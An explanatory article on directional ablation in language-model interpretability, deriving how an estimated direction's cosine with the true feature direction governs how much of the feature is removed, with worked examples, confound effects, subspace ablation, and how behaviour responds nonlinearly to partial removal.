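# Ablating an approximate feature direction: what its cosine with the true direction implies

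## What does it mean to ablate a feature direction, and why does its accuracy matter?

Directional ablation is a technique from interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. A researcher picks a direction in the space of a network's internal numbers that seems to represent some property, such as "this sentence is positive". The researcher then deletes that direction while the network runs and checks whether the network's behaviour changes. If it does, researchers usually conclude that the network relied on that property. The technique became common after work in 2024 traced whole behaviours of language models to single directions. It requires deleting the right direction, but researchers nearly always have only an estimate of it.

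### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation, written x. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers all work on a shared running total called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of every layer so far. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back in. The stream has hundreds of numbers per position in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. What one layer adds stays there unless another layer cancels it, so an intervention on the stream can affect everything downstream.

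A list of numbers can also be pictured as an arrow. For example, the activation (2, 1) is an arrow that runs two steps right and one step up. A unit vector is an arrow of length 1, used to specify a direction. The dot product of two arrows is found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. The dot product of an activation with a unit vector is how far the activation extends in that vector's direction.

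When both arrows have length 1, their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Even two arrows with a cosine of 0.9 are 26 degrees apart. Two arrows drawn at random on graph paper can easily lie close together, but in a space of many dimensions they are almost always nearly perpendicular. The typical size of their cosine is about one divided by the square root of the number of dimensions, or 0.02 in a space of 2,500 dimensions.

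The linear representation hypothesis says that features of the input correspond to directions in this space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. The strong form of the hypothesis covers all the features that a network uses. The survey lists counterexamples to this form, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak form covers only some features, and ablating one direction requires only that the feature under study be one of them.

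Lee and colleagues argue that even that smaller claim has a definite meaning only for a given model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature. They cite a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers on its activations told black stones from white ones with 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but told "my stone" from "your stone" with 99 percent accuracy. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that the fit to a direction is approximate anyway, and that directions can drift from one layer to the next.

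### Deleting a direction

Write u for the unit vector along which the feature really varies, and v for the unit vector that a researcher has estimated. Their cosine is c = u·v. Directional ablation replaces each activation x with

x' = x − (v·x)v.

The dot product v·x measures how far the activation x extends along v. Multiplying v by that number gives the component of x along v, which ablation subtracts from x. Replacing v with −v gives the same result because the two minus signs cancel.

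Suppose the estimate is perfect, with u and v both equal to (0.6, 0.8), and let x be (2, 1). Then v·x = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so ablation removes (1.2, 1.6) and leaves x' = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of x' with u is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so none of the feature remains. Now suppose a second input had the activation (0.8, −0.6) from the start, the same as the first except that the feature is absent. Ablation doesn't change it, so the two inputs now have the same activation at this point in the network, and no later layer can recover the difference from this activation.

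Later layers might recompute the feature from other tokens and add it back, so researchers usually repeat the deletion. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes the current practice as deleting the direction at every layer, at the input, middle and output of each block. Researchers often use the same v for all of these deletions. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for example, takes v from layer 40 and ablates it at all 80 layers. If the feature's direction changes between layers, a single v fits some layers better than others.

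The formula sets the component along v to zero, but an alternative is to set it to its average over some dataset. If the average of v·x were 1.5 in the example above, the result would be (1.7, 0.6) instead of (0.8, −0.6). Both versions erase the differences between inputs along v, because they give every input the same value there. Their results differ by a constant shift, which can matter if the component is rarely close to zero in the unmodified network.

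The question of which constant to use predates this literature. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) studied image classifiers by holding single units, or whole feature maps, at a fixed value. Perhaps surprisingly, in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, holding them at their mean did more damage than holding them at zero, so the team used zero throughout. A likely reason is that those networks used rectified linear units, which output exactly zero whenever they are inactive, so zero was a common value. The residual stream has no such default value, so the result may not carry over to it.

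Ablation differs from steering, which adds a vector to the activation, x' = x + αv, with a strength α that the researcher chooses. Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, whether or not the feature is present. Ablation has no strength to choose, and it removes more from activations with a larger component along v and nothing from those with none. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) links ablation to necessity (whether the behaviour needs the feature) and steering to sufficiency (whether the feature is enough to produce the behaviour), in each case only for the inputs tested.

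Ablating a direction and adding it can give different results. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, estimated a direction for valence, meaning how positive or negative a text feels. Deleting it from the open model Qwen3-8B cut sentiment classification accuracy by 37.2 percentage points, but adding multiples of such a direction to Qwen models had no measurable effect on the sentiment of the text they generated. Some of this difference may arise because Radwan measured accuracy with a separate classifier, trained on the model's unaltered activations, but measured steering on the model's own output.

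### Where the estimate comes from

The simplest way to compute v is the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on examples without the feature from the average on examples with it, then scales the result to length 1. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) write in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* that most steering methods rely on a single direction, typically obtained this way. They object that this method assumes a concept is represented the same way throughout the activation space, when activations often cluster by context.

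A linear probe classifies an activation as a yes or a no based on its dot product with a list of weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the probe's answers match the labels as well as possible, and the weights, scaled to length 1, then serve as v. The resulting direction separates the two groups of examples, but it may not be the direction in which the feature moves the activations.

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. It needs no labels beyond the choice of examples, and it finds the feature only if that feature varies most among them. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, took the first component of the positive examples alone. Radwan took the first component of nine averages, one for each of eight emotions and one for a neutral baseline.

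A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then look for a dictionary entry that becomes active when the feature is present. Each entry has two vectors, one that detects it and one that writes it back. Wu and colleagues used the first for detection and the second for steering. Ablating an entry often means setting its coefficient to zero. In a preliminary check, *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that ablating a single entry rarely changed the behaviour known to go with it, and turned to steering instead.

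Even on the same data these recipes return somewhat different directions.

### What researchers infer, and what they assume

A probe can detect a property in the activations even if the network doesn't use it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) therefore proposed removing the property and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. Researchers using this approach infer that the model needed the feature if the behaviour weakens after the ablation, and that it did not need the feature if the behaviour does not change.

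In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) ablated a sentiment direction in Pythia-2.8b. They used film reviews that the model already classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 percent. They trained the direction by searching for the v whose component, when copied from one input into another, best flips the model's answer. Deleting it at every token and every layer lowered accuracy to 62 percent. Guessing would score about 50, so the model lost 76 percent of its accuracy above chance. Deleting the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, while replacing the entire activation at each comma with an average activation lowered it by 19. This suggests that most of what the model used from the commas for this task lay along this one direction.

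To check whether ablating any direction would have hurt performance, Tigges and colleagues ran the same ablation on a small set of random directions and saw changes of less than 1 percent. This control is now routine and easy to set up, since making a random direction only requires drawing each entry of a vector from a normal distribution and scaling the vector to length 1. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) used it for a direction tied to a model's refusal to answer. In Qwen3-4B, the random vectors had a cosine of about 0 ± 0.02 with that direction, as expected from the geometry.

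*From Behavior to Mechanism* ran the full comparison twice, each time on 50 responses. Without ablation, 21 and 23 of the responses showed the behaviour under study, which the paper calls derailing. Deleting a random direction changed the wording of more than 80 percent of the responses, but the counts were similar, at 19 and 23. Deleting the estimated direction reduced the counts to 9 and 5.

How much such a control proves depends on its setup. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) warns that the effects of random directions vary enough for a single draw to mislead. Radwan used three random directions per model, and no average loss exceeded 0.88 points. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) used fifty and also matched the size of the change that ablation makes. A random vector of length 1 is as long as v, but activations may have a much smaller component along it,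 in which case ablating it changes them less. The study acknowledges that matching the size of the change does not equalise its direction or its downstream effects.

Methods sometimes fail this control. In two of the three cases in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), random deletions harmed task performance more than deletions by INLP, an older method that trains one probe after another and removes each probe's direction. Mean Projection and LEACE, the two newer methods, passed the control.

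Both halves of the inference depend on v being the feature's direction. If v is somewhat off, ablating it removes only part of the feature and also removes other information. A fall in behaviour may then be due to the loss of that other information, and behaviour that doesn't change may still depend on the part of the feature that remains. A random control cannot rule out these possibilities, because it compares v with an arbitrary direction rather than with the true direction u.

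The two runs of the derailing experiment estimated the direction from separate halves of the data, and the estimates had a cosine of 0.82, an angle of about 35 degrees, so at most one can equal u, and quite possibly neither does. The paper takes the 9 and 5 surviving derailments as a sign that the direction carries most but not all of the behaviour. The same counts could appear if u carried all of the behaviour and each estimate v captured only part of u.

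## How much of the true feature does an ablation remove at a given cosine?

If v has cosine c with the true direction u, ablating v removes a share c² of the difference that the feature makes between inputs. A cosine of 0.9 removes 81 percent, and a cosine of 0.7 removes about half. This rule assumes that the inputs don't also differ along any other components of v. It applies only to differences between activations, and the share removed from a single activation can be quite different.

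### What the deletion does to each coordinate

An inexact estimate points partly along u and partly along something else. Write w for that other direction, a unit vector perpendicular to u, so that

v = cu + sw, where s = √(1 − c²).

At c = 0.9, s is about 0.44. What w represents depends on where the error came from. If the positive film reviews behind the estimate were longer than the negative ones, w may partly encode length. If there were too few reviews, w is mostly noise.

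Split an activation in the same way:

x = au + bw + r.

Here a is the activation's coordinate along the true direction, b is its coordinate along w, and r is everything perpendicular to both. Since r is perpendicular to v as well, v·x = ca + sb, and ablation subtracts v multiplied by this number. The coordinate along u becomes

a − c(ca + sb) = s²a − csb,

the coordinate along w becomes

b − s(ca + sb) = c²b − csa,

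and r stays as it was.

These two results are s(sa − cb) and −c(sa − cb), so both depend on a and b only through sa − cb. Two activations with the same sa − cb and the same r become identical after the ablation, even if one had far more of the feature.

### The c² rule

The contrast is the difference in average activation between a group of inputs with the feature and a group without it. Suppose it is Δ along u and zero in every other direction. Ablation is linear, so the formula for its effect on an activation also applies to the contrast. Both groups have the same average b, so the terms with b cancel. The ablation therefore shrinks the contrast along u from Δ to s²Δ, removing c²Δ.

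The cosine enters twice. The contrast Δ has a component of cΔ along v, which ablation subtracts. Only a fraction c of that subtraction lies along u, so ablation removes c²Δ of the contrast along u.

The rest of the subtraction points along w. Ablation subtracts more of v from the activations that had the feature, so it also subtracts more of w from them. The two groups were equal along w before ablation and now differ by −csΔ. If w encodes length, later layers receive activations that encode a shorter length for texts with the feature than for texts without it, although the texts' lengths don't differ.

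With the original contrast set to 1, the sizes are:

| Cosine c | Angle | Removed along u (c²) | Left along u (s²) | Size of new contrast along w (cs) | Total length left (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 37° | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 46° | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
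| 0.5 | 60° | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 73° | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.95 |

Ablating a direction whose cosine with the true direction is 0.3 removes only 9 percent of the contrast along u, even though that cosine is far above chance in a space of thousands of dimensions. At the high-cosine end of the table, the off-target component is the larger problem. A cosine of 0.99 leaves just 2 percent of the contrast along u but creates a new contrast along w that is 14 percent of the original. For small angles, the contrast left along u grows with the square of the angle, while the new contrast grows in proportion to the angle itself.

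The new contrast is largest when the angle is 45 degrees, where c is about 0.71 and the contrast is exactly half the original. Below that cosine, the ablation removes more off-target than on-target. The ratio of off-target to on-target removal is s/c, which is 0.48 at a cosine of 0.9 and 3.2 at a cosine of 0.3.

The last column of the table gives the length of the whole remaining contrast, including its u and w components. By Pythagoras, this is √(s⁴ + c²s²) = s. At c = 0.9, either 19 percent or 44 percent is therefore a fair figure for how much of the contrast is left. A later layer whose readout direction is exactly u receives 19 percent of the original signal, while one whose readout direction matches the remaining contrast receives 44 percent. The 44 percent figure matters for whether a refitted probe can still find the feature.

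Derivations published for other purposes agree with these figures. *Sparse Separable Factor Analysis in the Complex Domain* (2026), a statistics paper, proves that the part of a unit vector outside an estimated subspace has squared length 1 − cos², or sin², of the angle between them, which is s² when the subspace is one-dimensional. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) shows that removing a share ε of a steering vector's squared length leaves a remainder of length √(1 − ε), whose cosine with the original vector is also √(1 − ε). Both equal s when ε = c². At c = 0.9, what survives of the contrast is therefore 64 degrees from u, so most of it points along w.

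*From Behavior to Mechanism* reports two split-half estimates of the derailing direction, with a cosine of 0.82. If one of them were exactly right, ablating the other would remove 67 percent of the contrast and create a new contrast 47 percent as large as the original. The paper also reports a ridge-regularised direction, which comes from a regression that penalises large weights. It separated test items about as well as the difference in means did, but its two versions had a cosine of only 0.29, so ablating one would remove about 8 percent of a contrast along the other. Directions that separate the same examples equally well can therefore differ greatly in what their ablation removes.

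### The sign of the cosine, and deletions that are not projections

The sign of c makes no difference to ablation, but it matters for steering because adding αv moves the coordinate along u by αc, which is the wrong way if c is negative.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) describes an example of this from tests of sparse autoencoders on a small artificial network whose true features were known. Bal matched each feature to the dictionary entry with the largest cosine, ignoring the sign, and counted 0.90 or more as a match. His first steering code pushed every matched entry in the positive direction. In a check case where the entry pointed opposite to the feature, with a main weight of −0.82, the measured effect was exactly zero because the push went the wrong way, into a region where the network's output unit was already clipped to zero. After he corrected the sign,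 the effect was positive.

The c² rule holds when a researcher deletes a component by projection, but Bal's experiments also show that it can fail when the researcher instead sets a dictionary entry's coefficient to zero. That coefficient depends on a separate detecting vector and a selection step. In Bal's better autoencoder, two of 22 features each matched an entry, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, yet ablating the entry had no effect. The network stored these features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the autoencoder used one entry for each pair. That entry was active for only one feature of the pair, so its coefficient was already zero for the other. Projecting out the entry's direction would have removed nearly all of either feature.

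### When the groups differ in more than the feature

The c² rule requires the two groups to have the same average b. Suppose instead that they differ by β along w. The contrast along u after ablation is then

s²Δ − csβ,

which can be smaller or larger than the rule predicts.

This case is common with the difference in means, because the confound that skews the estimate is also present in the data used to compute it. In an example with invented numbers, positive reviews exceed negative ones by 8 along sentiment (u) and by 6 along length (w). The total difference has length 10, so the estimated direction is v = 0.8u + 0.6w and its cosine with the true direction is 0.8. On these same reviews, the sentiment contrast after ablation is 0.36 × 8 − 0.48 × 6 = 0, so the ablation looks perfect. On new reviews of matched length, β is zero and 2.88 of the original 8 remains, which is the 36 percent in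 the table. If the negative reviews in a third dataset are longer by the same margin, 5.76 remains, or 72 percent.

A researcher who checks the ablation on the data that produced v will therefore overestimate how much of the feature it removes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the corresponding point about LEACE, which equalises the average activations of the two groups exactly on the data used to fit it, but not necessarily on new data.

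He and colleagues also work out what remains on new data when the only error is sampling noise. If δ is the true difference between the group means and ξ is the error in its estimate, then v points along δ + ξ. Ablating v removes δ + ξ completely, so whatever is left of δ must be the negative of whatever is left of ξ. When the error is small compared with δ, the length of this remainder hardly depends on δ. Doubling δ therefore leaves about the same absolute remainder, and the share that remains, s, roughly halves.

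Equal group means also define complete removal for linear classifiers. As He and colleagues explain, some linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if the means differ. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how language models represent true and false statements, connects this result to the difference in means. To make the means equal by deleting only one direction, a researcher has to delete the direction of the mean difference. Any other v leaves a difference of length s times the original.

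### What happens to a single activation

For one activation, b doesn't cancel against anything. Suppose that c = 0.9, a = 2 and b = 10, again with invented numbers. The rule for contrasts would suggest that the coordinate along u falls from 2 to 0.38. It actually becomes

0.19 × 2 − 0.392 × 10 ≈ −3.5.

The activation had a moderate amount of the feature before the ablation and has a larger amount of the opposite after it. Here v·x was about 6.2, mostly because of w, with b contributing 4.4 and a contributing 1.8. Ablation subtracted all 6.2 along v, and since v lies mostly along u, the coordinate along u fell by 5.5.

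The size of the error depends on b. With a = 2, the ablation reduces the coordinate along u to zero when b is about 0.97 and makes it negative when b is larger. If b is −10, the coordinate rises from 2 to 4.3, so the ablation strengthens the feature it was meant to delete.

The c² rule still holds for differences in this example. A second input with a = 0 and the same b = 10 ends up at −3.9 along u. The two inputs started 2 apart and are now 0.38 apart, which is 19 percent of the original gap. However, both have moved by roughly twice the original gap or more. A later layer that compares the coordinate with a fixed threshold could respond much more strongly to that shared movement than to the reduced gap.

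Large values of b are plausible in real models. According to *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026), activations at the last layer cluster around one shared direction far from the origin, so ablating an estimate that overlaps this direction removes some of the shared background from every input.

Setting the component along v to its average, instead of to zero, prevents this kind of overshoot. Suppose half the inputs have a = 2, half have a = 0, and all have b = 10. Replacing v·x by its average moves the two groups to 1.19 and 0.81 along u. They are again 0.38 apart, but now lie on either side of their old average of 1. However, using the average corrects only for the part of b that inputs share. Any variation in b between inputs still shifts each activation along u by an amount unrelated to its own a.

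### A limit that holds for every activation

One limit needs no assumptions about b. Let n = su − cw, the unit vector that lies in the same plane as u and w and is perpendicular to v. Then u = cv + sn, as multiplying out confirms. After the ablation x' has no component along v, so

u·x' = s(n·x').

A dot product with a unit vector can't exceed the length of the other vector, and removing a component never makes an activation longer. Therefore

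|u·x'| ≤ s‖x'‖ ≤ s‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. If v is exact, s is zero and nothing can remain along u.

For the activation with a = 2 and b = 10, and nothing in r, the length is 10.2 and the limit is 4.4, not far above the actual value of 3.5. If r instead has length 100, the limit rises to 44, even though the coordinate was originally 2 and nothing changes along u and w. The length of an activation includes everything in it, so when most of that is background unrelated to the feature, s‖x‖ gives very little information about the feature.

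The limit is more useful when applied to contrasts, because background that the groups share cancels. If the average activations of two groups differ by a vector of length D, then at most sD of contrast can remain along u, whatever the confounds are. In the film review example, D was 10 and s was 0.6, so the limit was 6. The worst dataset came close, with 5.76 remaining.

### How much variance is left

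Some researchers have no clean pair of groups and ask instead how much the activations still vary along u. From the formula for the new coordinate, this variance is

s⁴Var(a) + c²s²Var(b) − 2cs³Cov(a, b).

If b is always zero, or any other constant, only the first term remains, and the ablation leaves s⁴ of the original variance. At c = 0.9 that is 3.6 percent. This agrees with the 19 percent in the table, because variance scales with the square and 0.19² ≈ 0.036.

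Now suppose the activations are isotropic, meaning they vary equally in all directions. The covariance is then zero, and the other two terms add up to s² of the original variance, or 19 percent at c = 0.9. Of that 19 percent, 3.6 points come from the feature, and the other 15.4 are variation along w that the ablation has moved onto u. Variance along u after an ablation is therefore a poor measure of how much of the feature is left.

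Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If w is a high-variance direction, ablating v can even increase the variance along u. When a and b are uncorrelated, this happens if Var(b) is more than (1 + s²)/s² times Var(a). At c = 0.9 that threshold is about 6.3, which corresponds to a standard deviation along w about 2.5 times that along u. Measuring only the variance along v would not reveal the increase, because that variance is zero after any ablation of v.

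### Ablating more than once

Deleting the same v a second time has no effect, because the activation no longer has a component along v. Repeating the deletion at every layer therefore does not reduce the fraction s² of the contrast that the first deletion left along u.

A second estimate with a different error does remove more. Let v₁ = cu + sw₁ and v₂ = cu + sw₂, with w₁ and w₂ perpendicular to each other, as the noise in two independent samples would roughly be. Start with a contrast of 1 along u. Ablating v₁ leaves s²u − csw₁. The component of this along v₂ is cs², since w₁ is perpendicular to v₂. Subtracting it leaves

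s⁴u − csw₁ − cs³w₂.

At c = 0.9, the first ablation reduces the contrast along u from 1 to 0.19, and the second reduces it to 0.036. The second ablation reduces the total length only from 0.44 to 0.40, because it leaves the part along w₁ intact. If the two estimates share a confound, w₁ and w₂ are not perpendicular and the second ablation removes less, or nothing if the errors are identical.

Ablating v₁ and then v₂ also gives a different result from deleting both at once, because the two directions overlap and subtracting along v₂ puts a little back along v₁. Deleting the plane they span leaves s²/(1 + c²) of the contrast along u, or 10.5 percent at c = 0.9, compared with 3.6 percent after the two separate steps. But deleting the plane leaves a smaller total length, 0.32 instead of 0.40, and leaves nothing along v₁ or v₂.

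### Deleting a subspace

Researchers who doubt that one direction captures a feature often delete several. Let q₁, …, q_k be perpendicular unit vectors, and let P be the projection onto the subspace that they span. Ablating the subspace replaces x with x − Px. The share of a contrast along u that this removes is the squared length of u's projection onto the subspace:

‖Pu‖² = (u·q₁)² + … + (u·q_k)².

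If two perpendicular directions each have a cosine of 0.6 with u, ablating either one removes 36 percent of the contrast, and ablating both removes 72 percent. ‖Pu‖² is also the squared cosine of the smallest angle between u and any vector in the subspace, called a principal angle. When k = 1, this gives the c² rule. *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (2025) measures the overlap of two subspaces by adding up the squared cosines of their principal angles, and notes that for two single directions the sum reduces to the squared cosine between them.

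Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, measured the same quantity, which they call coverage, in five language models. For sentiment, they took positive and negative reviews from some domains and found the 20 directions in which the activations varied most. They then measured what share of the squared length of the difference between positive and negative reviews in a new domain lay within those 20 directions. On average, it was 96 percent in Qwen 2.5 3B, 85 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and 43 percent in OLMo 3 7B. They were studying which directions to keep, but the figures also apply to ablation. Ablating the 20 directions in the OLMo model would remove 43 percent of that squared length, about as much as ablating one direction with a cosine of 0.65.

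Ablating even a random subspace removes something. The squared cosines of u with all d axes add up to 1, so a random direction accounts for 1/d of the total on average, and k random perpendicular directions account for k/d. *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) gives this argument, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) derives the average exactly and bounds how far a random draw is likely to stray from it. By those bounds, a random subspace of 32 dimensions has less than a 1 percent chance of removing more than twice its average share. A single random direction is much less predictable and exceeds twice its average about one time in six, but in a space of 2,500 dimensions, twice that average is only 0.08 percent.

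The same average, k/d, applies to quantities other than a contrast. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the baseline for how much of a model's training signal falls within a concept's subspace. A random subspace also contains k/d of the activations' total variance on average, however unevenly the activations are spread.

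Deleting one random direction from a large model as a control removes almost nothing of any given feature, but deleting many removes a lot. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) compared the subspaces that INLP removes, probe by probe, with random subspaces of the same size. In layers with 128 dimensions, deleting 32 random directions removes a quarter of each feature's contrast on average, and deleting 100 removes 78 percent. In a transformer that Jiang trained to track how deeply brackets are nested, deleting 32 random directions removed about 4 percent of the accuracy above chance, and deleting 100 removed 59 percent.

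Deleting 256 random directions out of 768 in the pretrained model Pythia-160M removes a third of every feature's contrast on average. Deleting them removed 42 percent of the accuracy above chance on the bracket task, but only 2 percent on parity, the task of telling whether a string of bits has contained an even or odd number of ones so far.

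## Does behaviour change in proportion to the part removed?

Behaviour usually doesn't change in proportion to the part removed. The c² rule gives the share of a contrast that an ablation removes from the activations, but behaviour depends on how later layers respond to what is left. If they respond in proportion to the feature, removing 64 percent of the contrast removes 64 percent of the effect. If they respond only when the feature exceeds some level, the same ablation can remove almost none of the effect or almost all of it.

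### A threshold example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model shows a behaviour with probability

P = σ(2(a − 2.5)).

Here a is the activation's coordinate along u, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0. When a = 5, the model shows the behaviour with probability 0.993. When a = 0, the probability is 0.007, so ablating u itself would lower it by 0.987. To exclude off-target effects, suppose also that the activation has no component along w and that w has no effect on later layers. Ablating v then leaves a coordinate of 5s² along u.

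| Cosine c | Contrast removed (c²) | Coordinate left along u | Probability after ablation | Share of full effect | Observed drop ÷ c² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 2.55 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.80 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 1.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.17 |

At a cosine of 0.5, the ablation removes 25 percent of the contrast but only 7 percent of the effect, because the curve is nearly flat around a = 5. At 0.8, it removes 64 percent of the contrast and 81 percent of the effect, because the coordinate has passed the steep part of the curve.

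The last column shows the observed drop divided by c², which a researcher might calculate to try to correct for the imperfect direction. The right answer is 0.987 in every row. At a cosine of 0.5 the correction gives less than a third of that, and at 0.8 it gives 1.24, which is impossible because a probability can't fall by more than 1. The correction is nearly right at 0.7 only because this curve happens to be symmetric about the midpoint between 0 and 5.

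Let behaviour be a function f of the coordinate. Ablation moves the coordinate from a to (1 − c²)a, which is a fraction c² of the way to 0. If f is linear between a and 0, the behaviour also moves a fraction c² of the way from f(a) to f(0), and dividing the measured change by c² gives the full effect. If f is convex, like a², it lies below the straight line between those endpoints, so the behaviour drops by more than c² of the full effect. If f is concave, flattening out at high values, it lies above the line and the behaviour drops by less. The S-shaped curve is convex at low values and concave at high ones, so dividing by c² can overestimate or underestimate the full effect.

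Measuring the behaviour in log-odds avoids the curvature that comes from converting log-odds to probabilities. In this example the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), equal 2(a − 2.5), which is linear in a. Exact ablation lowers them from 5 to −5, a fall of 10. Ablation at a cosine of 0.5 lowers them from 5 to 2.5, a fall of 2.5. Dividing that fall by the squared cosine, 0.25, gives 10, so the correction recovers the effect of exact ablation here. In a real network the log-odds of two answers may still depend on the feature in a nonlinear way, since many layers can lie between the ablation and the output.

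The change in behaviour also depends on how strongly each input had the feature before ablation. The probability falls below one half only if as² is less than 2.5, which requires c² to exceed 1 − 2.5/a. The cosine must therefore exceed about 0.41 when a = 3, 0.71 when a = 5, and 0.87 when a = 10. Ablating the same estimated direction could abolish a behaviour on a dataset where the feature is weak and barely change it on one where the feature is strong.

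### Outputs that shift without flipping

Counting changed outputs has the same problem. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an ablation of 16 sparse-autoencoder features that carry the signal a truth probe reads. A model judged 800 statements true or false under a prompt that encouraged deception. The ablation shifted the model's decision variable consistently towards "false", but only 90 answers changed, 86 from "true" to "false" and 4 the other way. Another 624 answers stayed "true".

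The answers alone show an 11 percent effect, but the consistent shift suggests that the ablation acted on far more than 11 percent of the statements, and that most answers began too far from the boundary to cross it. The result can't test the c² rule because no cosine with a true direction is available, but it does illustrate how a threshold can hide much of an ablation's effect.

The derailing experiment in *From Behavior to Mechanism* also used counts, which fell by 57 percent in one run and 78 percent in the other. If each estimated direction had a cosine of 0.82 with the true direction, the same as with the other estimate, dividing by c² would give full effects of 85 and 116 percent, and the second figure is again impossible. The surviving derailments may be the responses in which the feature was strongest before ablation, in which case a better direction could eliminate them. They may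 equally have another cause, and we can't tell which from the counts alone.

### Activation plateaus

The curvature can also arise inside the network, before the output. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, reported early evidence of this in GPT-2 small. They took the residual stream activation near the start of the network, at the last token of a ten-token text, and rotated it towards a random direction while keeping its length fixed. They then measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed.

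For activations from real text, the predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Heimersheim and Mendel called such flat regions activation plateaus. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution had no plateau.

Ablation is partly a rotation too. Removing the component v·x from an activation x turns it by an angle whose sine is |v·x|/‖x‖. If the component is one tenth as long as the activation, the angle is only about 6 degrees, well inside a 40-degree plateau where rotation has little effect. But the plateau was measured along random directions, and the network may be much more sensitive to the directions it uses, so ablating a single direction could still change behaviour.

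Heimersheim and Mendel tried to test this by rotating activations towards other real activations, whose difference from the original should consist of actual features. The predictions changed at smaller angles than with random directions. Heimersheim later wrote that he had become less confident in this comparison, because follow-up work from September 2024 suggested that the choice of random baseline might explain much of the gap. A commenter on the original post also objected that a well-behaved model with linear features would produce the same results without superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions. Heimersheim conceded that other theories could fit but maintained that any explanation of the results still needs some kind of error correction.

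The result is also difficult to apply to ablation. The proposed explanation concerns features that a perturbation switches on. It does not cover the weakening of features already present, which are what ablation targets.

### Feature-specific error correction

Two years later, Heimersheim returned to the question with a stricter design. Features in superposition have slightly overlapping directions, so each active feature produces a small false signal along others. In theory, a network that computes with such features must suppress these false signals while remaining sensitive to real ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for this pattern by comparing single candidate directions with mixtures of two.

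Their main experiments rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and measured how far the residual stream moved at the second-to-last layer. For each direction, they took the median response over 30 short texts and found the smallest rotation angle at which it crossed a threshold, set at half the largest response that both directions in a pair could reach alone. They then repeated the measurement for a range of mixtures of the two directions.

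They modelled the response to a displacement z as

R(z) = F(Σ kᵢ|fᵢ·z|^p),

where the fᵢ are feature directions, each kᵢ is the network's sensitivity to one of them, and F is some function that they leave unspecified. The exponent p determines how the network treats mixtures. Scale each of two perpendicular directions so that a push of size 1 along it just reaches the threshold. An equal mixture then needs a push of size

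2^(1/2 − 1/p).

At p = 2 the ratio is exactly 1, so splitting a push between the two directions makes no difference. At p = 3 the mixture needs a push 12 percent larger, and the increase approaches 41 percent as p grows. An exponent above 2 therefore means the network responds more to the individual directions than to their mixtures.

The study took its candidate features from differences in means for 33 concepts, including sentiment, verb tense, and human and programming languages. Over 318 pairs of nearly perpendicular directions, the average exponent was 2.42 and the median 2.30, compared with an average of 2.03 for random directions. To address the baseline problem from 2024, the study also tested directions made by averaging differences between unrelated texts. These directions share the statistics of real activations but represent no particular concept, and their average exponent was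 2.05. Exponents for concept directions also exceeded 2 in five other models.

The exponent differs from 2 consistently but slightly. By the formula above, an exponent of 2.3 means that an equal mixture of the two directions needs a push about 5 percent larger than either direction alone.

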